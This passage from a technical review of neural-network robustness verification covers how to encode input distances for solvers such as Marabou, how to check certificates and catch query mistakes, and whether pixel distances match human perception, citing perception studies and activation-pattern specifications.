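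For the Euclidean distance, the tolerance applies to the squared distance. At a radius of 0.002 the squared radius is 0.000004, so a tolerance of 0.000001 allows points up to 12 per cent too far away. Measuring the changes in thousandths instead of whole units makes the same tolerance harmless. It is also more accurate to square the difference xᵢ − cᵢ directly than to expand the square into xᵢ² − 2cᵢxᵢ + cᵢ². If a pixel moves from 0.5 to 0.5002, the true square is 0.00000004, and in seven-digit arithmetic the rounding errors in the expanded terms are about as large.

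Tolerances of this kind make the region larger, so on their own they produce false counterexamples rather than false proofs. Errors in the solver's calculations can cause either.

### Checking the answer

A user can check a counterexample by running the deployed network on it, with the software and hardware used in practice, and calculating its distance from the centre. Stored pixel values are exact binary fractions, so a short program can compute the Manhattan or squared Euclidean distance without rounding. If the check fails, the query is undecided, because a genuine counterexample may exist nearby.

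A claim that no counterexample exists needs a certificate, which for linear constraints is a list of multipliers, one for each inequality. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results must give a contradiction. In the toy network at Manhattan radius 0.6, every multiplier is 1 if the ReLU is active. Adding x₁ ≤ t₁, x₂ ≤ t₂, t₁ + t₂ ≤ 0.6 and the condition for a tie, 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂, gives 1 ≤ 0.6. If the ReLU is inactive, class B scores 0, which contradicts the requirement that it score at least 1. A certificate for a larger network has one such list for every combination of cases the solver had to consider. A checker that uses fractions can confirm the certificate without relying on the solver's arithmetic.

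The constraint types listed earlier for which Marabou 2.0 can produce certificates are enough to encode the Manhattan distance, and also the Hamming distance when using sign constraints to count. Marabou 2.0 can't produce certificates for products of variables, so it can't produce them for a squared Euclidean distance.

A Euclidean proof can still be checkable if it uses planes around the ball, as in the earlier section on linear approximations. At radius 0.6, one plane was enough for the toy network:

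0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ ≤ 0.433.

The checker must first confirm that the plane does not cut into the ball. It can do this without a square root by testing that 0.433² is at least 0.36 × (0.6² + 0.4²), which is 0.1872. The rest of the proof is linear and can have an ordinary certificate. The solver never handles a square, and the user's own program needs only one extra test per plane.

Even a perfect certificate applies only to the network computed in exact real arithmetic. It removes doubts about the solver, but it doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network, which caused many of the failures that Jia and Rinard found.

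### Mistakes in the query

A solver's answer can also be correct for a different region than the user intended, and input scaling is a common cause. Many MNIST networks subtract 0.1307 from each pixel and divide by 0.3081, so a radius of 0.1 in pixel values becomes about 0.325 at the network's input. A user who enters 0.1 there verifies less than a third of the intended radius. Colour images often have a different divisor for each channel, so no single converted radius is correct. A box then only needs different bounds for each channel, but a Euclidean ball becomes an ellipsoid and a Manhattan ball needs a weight for each channel. The safest solution is to write the distance in the original pixel values and include the scaling as the network's first layer.

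Leaving out the valid pixel range makes the search region too large. With a Manhattan radius of 5 and no other limits, a solver can set one pixel to 5 even though white is 1. Proofs of robustness still hold because the region includes every valid image within the radius, but a counterexample may not be a valid image. Clipping it to the valid range never increases its distance from the original but may restore the correct class, so the user has to run the network again on the clipped image.

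The encoding must also specify whether a tie between class scores counts as a counterexample. It did in an earlier version of Tjeng and Tedrake's paper, but not in the final version. The toy network is robust at Manhattan radius 1 only if ties don't count. Floating-point solvers cannot reliably distinguish "greater than" from "at least", so a result that depends on this choice is too close to the limit to trust.

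Errors can also come from the geometry, as when Gopinath and colleagues reversed the inequality between the Manhattan and Euclidean distances. A small test with a known answer catches many such errors. If the toy network's centre c moves to (0.2, −0.1), a tie requires the sum to rise by 0.9, and the least distances are 0.45 for Chebyshev, about 0.636 for Euclidean and 0.9 for Manhattan. A correct encoding should give "unsatisfiable" just below each value and "satisfiable" just above it. The test needs a nonzero centre because a query that omits c would still pass at (0, 0).

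## Whether an encodable distance captures the similarity that matters

A solver can prove robustness over exactly the ball that the user intended, but that ball may not be worth checking. Some researchers treat robustness under a simple distance as a minimum standard, because they consider a network faulty if a tiny change under any distance alters the class. Others reply that pixel distances have little to do with which images people would call alike, so encoding another one is wasted effort. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the usual examples. A slight rotation is almost invisible but produces a large distance, while removing a few important edges can change what an image shows even though the distance is small.

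Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it, and they left the search for a better one to future work. But they relied on p-metrics as reasonable approximations for images. One of their attacks fooled Inception v3, a large image classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Nobody can see a change of one step on a scale from 0 to 255, so we can call the network's answer an error without a theory of perception.

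### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether people start to notice changes at a fixed distance. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until it became just noticeable. There were ten kinds of change, including two adversarial attacks. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If people judged by one of these distances, they would notice every kind of change to a given image at about the same distance. The medians were far apart, here with colour values from 0 to 255:

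| Distance | Image | Change noticed at the smaller distance | Change noticed at the larger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | cat | rectangle of 101 × 101 pixels: 12 | rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels: 35 |
| Euclidean | macaw | adversarial attack: 1,049 | whole image: 4,402 |
| Manhattan | panda | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | adversarial attack: 1,068,581 |

One comparison ruled out every p-metric. Two of the changes each altered 288 red values in the cat picture by the same amount, so any p-metric gives them the same size. But participants noticed the change at a median strength of 37 when the altered values were around the eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered.

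Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM, distances between a network's hidden values, and a form of the Wasserstein distance. Their Wasserstein result does not apply to the transport distance from the earlier section, because they treated images as one-dimensional histograms instead of moving brightness across the pixel grid. The closest match was the 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, and even that varied considerably. The 3-norm has no exact linear encoding, but a proof for the box of the same radius also covers the 3-norm ball.

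Hameed and György (2021) argue for SSIM in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*. Their SSIM-limited attacks broke adversarially trained classifiers and produced images of better perceptual quality than a norm-based attack with a similar success rate. So SSIM may help filter out low-quality images even though it does not predict when people notice a change.

People seem to agree with each other about which images look similar. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the five images closest to a given one. Their choices were consistent but differed from a ranking by Manhattan distance. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants picked the 20 most altered images from a set of 40, which contained ten images from each of four attacks with the same Chebyshev limit. They picked 84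 per cent of the images from one attack and about 30 per cent from each of two others. Dropping the distance limit does not guarantee similarity either. *SCOOTER* (2025), which collected more than 30,000 ratings, found that people easily recognise images from "unrestricted" attacks as altered, although earlier papers had called such changes imperceptible.

These studies are good evidence that a ball is not the set of changes that nobody would notice. They are weaker evidence against robustness proofs, because a proof is useful if the correct class stays the same throughout the ball, even if some changes are noticeable. For example, a person can notice a scratch on a traffic sign and still read the sign.

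### Balls that contain another class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the correct class can change inside balls of commonly used sizes. For each of 100 random MNIST test images, their program found a training image of another digit, shifted and rotated it to fit, and used the difference to alter the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

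| Limit on the change | Success of the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev distance 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Chebyshev distance 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Hamming distance, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |

They then tested a classifier with a proof that at least 87 per cent of its answers on the test set were correct and stayed the same within a Chebyshev distance of 0.4. On the program's images at that distance, the classifier gave the original digit 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the people on only 63 per cent. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them on 12 per cent. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed many answers that people would call wrong. Training for robustness at a larger radius made such errors more common.

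Let s be the distance from the centre of the ball to the nearest input that people would put in a different class. If the radius is larger than s, a network that is robust throughout the ball must misclassify some input in it. If the radius is smaller than s, the network can still fail on harmless changes outside the ball. To avoid both problems, a distance would have to place every input of the same class nearer than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it and one labelled example per class could classify a new input correctly by finding the nearest example.

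That is a strong argument against looking for the perfect distance, but local robustness only needs a radius below s, and most solver queries probably meet this condition. The FocusBranch experiments let at most six pixels change, compared with the 26 above. The MNIST benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2021 used Chebyshev radii of at most 0.05. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues cite a case where a Chebyshev change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, while the vision transformer benchmark uses 1/255. Still, s differs between images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that some pairs of classes are easier to confuse in this way than others, which makes it hard to choose one radius for a whole data set.

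Some unperturbed images are ambiguous, so even a small ball around one can contain images that people would label differently. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at Chebyshev radii of 0.03 and 0.05. They called a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label, for example when a sloppy 0 also looks like a 6. They used nine other classifiers in place of the expert, and normally counted a label as acceptable if at least three of them chose it. By this standard, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples (5.7 per cent) were false positives.

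Checking one network by hand at radius 0.03 gave a higher rate of false positives. The paper reports 12.86 per cent, but its own counts give 79 out of 695, or 11.4 per cent. Afzal and colleagues then changed the query to let the network choose any label that the nine classifiers accepted for the original image. False positives fell to 22 out of 682, and the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307. The new query would work with any distance because it changes only the condition on the scores. It matters more for the dispute that almost nine in ten of the original counterexamples were real errors, which supports treating small balls as a minimum standard.

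### From one distance to another

If robustness under one distance implied robustness under the others, the choice would hardly matter. A linear example shows why it may not. Suppose that a class changes when a weighted sum of 100 features rises by 1, and compare two sets of weights:

| Weights | Least Chebyshev distance | Least Euclidean distance | Least Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every feature | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
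| 1 for one feature, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the first set to the second makes the classifier ten times more robust under the Chebyshev distance and ten times less robust under the Manhattan distance. Training against input changes bounded in Chebyshev distance favors this kind of concentration.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks defended against Chebyshev changes can be less robust under the Hamming distance than undefended ones, and remain vulnerable to Euclidean changes. The survey gives no figures, but Carlini, Katz and colleagues report some from their Reluplex searches. Adversarial training more than quadrupled the mean least Chebyshev distance to an adversarial example, but the Manhattan distances at which their attack succeeded were only slightly larger than on the plain network.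 This is weak evidence, because an attack gives only an upper limit on the least distance.

Proofs can be combined, however. Wang and colleagues describe work by Croce and Hein that derives guarantees for a whole range of p-metrics from guarantees for two of them. A simple version uses a proof for a box of radius r and one for a Manhattan ball of radius R, where neither region contains the other. Any input outside both has at least one feature that changed by more than r and a total change of more than R. Its Euclidean distance from the centre is therefore more than

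√(r² + (R − r)²/(n − 1)).

For an MNIST image, proving robustness over both the box with r = 0.1 and the Manhattan ball with R = 5 guarantees robustness up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.202. The box alone would give 0.1 and the Manhattan ball alone 0.179, so an exact Manhattan query can be useful even to someone who cares about another distance.

### Activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object that proofs about balls around known images rarely cover new images. Any two MNIST images of the same digit are considerably more than 0.05 apart in Chebyshev distance. In one of their examples, a test image of a 1 was more than 0.2 away from the nearest training image, also a 1, which had an adversarial example at distance 0.2. Any Chebyshev ball around the training image that includes the test image therefore also includes the adversarial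 example.

"Toward Reliable Neural Specifications" proposes describing a class by which units of the network are active. An activation pattern lists some units that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. The pattern for a digit includes every unit that is in the same state for at least a fraction δ of that digit's training images. The solver then looks for an input that fits the pattern but gets another class. This query needs no distance, and it is easier for Marabou because the ReLUs in the pattern need no case splits.

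Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, so fewer images fit it:

| δ | Test images of a 1 that fit the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 84 per cent of the test images of a 1, although the abstract gives this figure for MNIST as a whole. Over all ten digits, 78 per cent of test images fit the pattern for their digit. The paper shows the full proof only for the digit 1. It also reports a proof that no input fits the patterns of two digits at once, but this proof fails at δ = 1.

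Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with boxes. They took seven MNIST queries from VNN-COMP 2021 with known counterexamples and also required the inputs to fit the pattern. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved robustness for all seven at radius 0.05 and for six at radius 0.3. On seven CIFAR-10 queries, each checked against only one wrong class, it proved robustness for six at radius 0.012 and three at 0.12 with δ = 0.9.

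The old counterexamples still exist, but the pattern excludes them from the claim. A system that relied on such a proof would have to check whether each input follows the pattern and treat those that don't as unverified, including 16 per cent of ordinary 1s. The pattern also comes from the network, not from human judgement of what a 1 looks like. In the toy network, the only ReLU is inactive when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the network outputs class A throughout that half of the square. A proof for this pattern covers (−1, 1), which is far from the centre, but not (0.1, 0.1), which is close to it. Patterns therefore seem better as an addition to distances than as a replacement.

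### Inputs that cannot occur

A ball usually contains inputs that the network would never receive. Izza and Marques-Silva note that robustness tools built on solvers normally treat every point as possible, including a record that gives an elderly person a young age. Proofs of robustness remain valid, but a counterexample may be an input that cannot occur. An extra constraint can exclude such records, but excluding impossible photographs is much harder because nobody has a formula for them. A probability distribution would not solve the problem, since it can make an input unlikely without ruling it out. Izza and Marques-Silva also see no clear way to build one into a solver.

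Sometimes almost none of the inputs in the ball can occur in practice. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a box of radius 0.002 around such an image, the radius Joosse used, contains no other 8-bit image. If the classifier only ever receives 8-bit images, a proof at this radius is useless and a counterexample cannot occur in use. (Joosse's images were not restricted to these levels, because he had added noise.) A counterexample is still a warning, since a slightly larger box probably contains 8-bit counterexamples.

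Izza and Marques-Silva also criticise checking robustness at sampled inputs. Any classifier with real-valued features that predicts more than one class has inputs next to a class boundary, such as (0.5, 0.5) in the toy network, where it fails the robustness check at every positive radius. A proof around one input is valid for that input whatever happens elsewhere, so they go too far in concluding that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be. But they are right that a high score on sampled images does not mean the whole classifier is robust. Not every boundary point should count as a fault, though, since a classifier that tells two digits apart must have a boundary between them.

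### Where the application supplies the distance

Carlini and Wagner note that each domain needs its own distance. Someone who alters a malicious file to get it past a classifier does not care how similar the new file looks, only that it still does its job. In applications like these, the distance can come from the problem itself, and often so can the radius:

| What can change | Suitable distance | Source of the radius |
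|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings, each with its own tolerance | Chebyshev, scaled for each reading | the sensors' specifications |
| Sensor readings with correlated normal errors | Mahalanobis | the share of errors to cover |
| Faulty pixels | Hamming, counted per pixel | the number of faults tolerated |
| Entries in a record, each with a cost per unit of change | weighted Manhattan | the attacker's budget |

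With two correlated readings, for example, a Mahalanobis radius of 2.45 covers 95 per cent of the errors. These cases are the best candidates for an exact encoding because none of them depends on human perception, and replacing the distance with a box would change the property being verified.

### What would settle the dispute

For photographs, the disagreement is partly about measurable facts. The most useful study would test whether certificates under one distance predict failures in use better than those under another. Researchers could take a dozen small classifiers with similar accuracy and compute the largest provable radius around the same images under each distance. They would then run the classifiers on new images from real cameras, with noise, faulty pixels and changing light, and have people label those images. If networks with larger Manhattan radii failed less often, even among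 networks with similar Chebyshev radii, the Manhattan distance would be worth encoding. The study should also test a much simpler predictor, the gap between a classifier's two highest scores, because a certificate that predicts failures no better than this gap isn't worth hours of solver time.

No such study seems to exist. An easier first step would be to repeat the manual check of Afzal and colleagues with other distances. People would label the counterexamples that a solver returns under each distance, with radii chosen so that the solver finds counterexamples for the same share of images under every distance. If most of the counterexamples under a distance were ambiguous digits, that distance would be a poor choice for MNIST, however well a solver could handle it.
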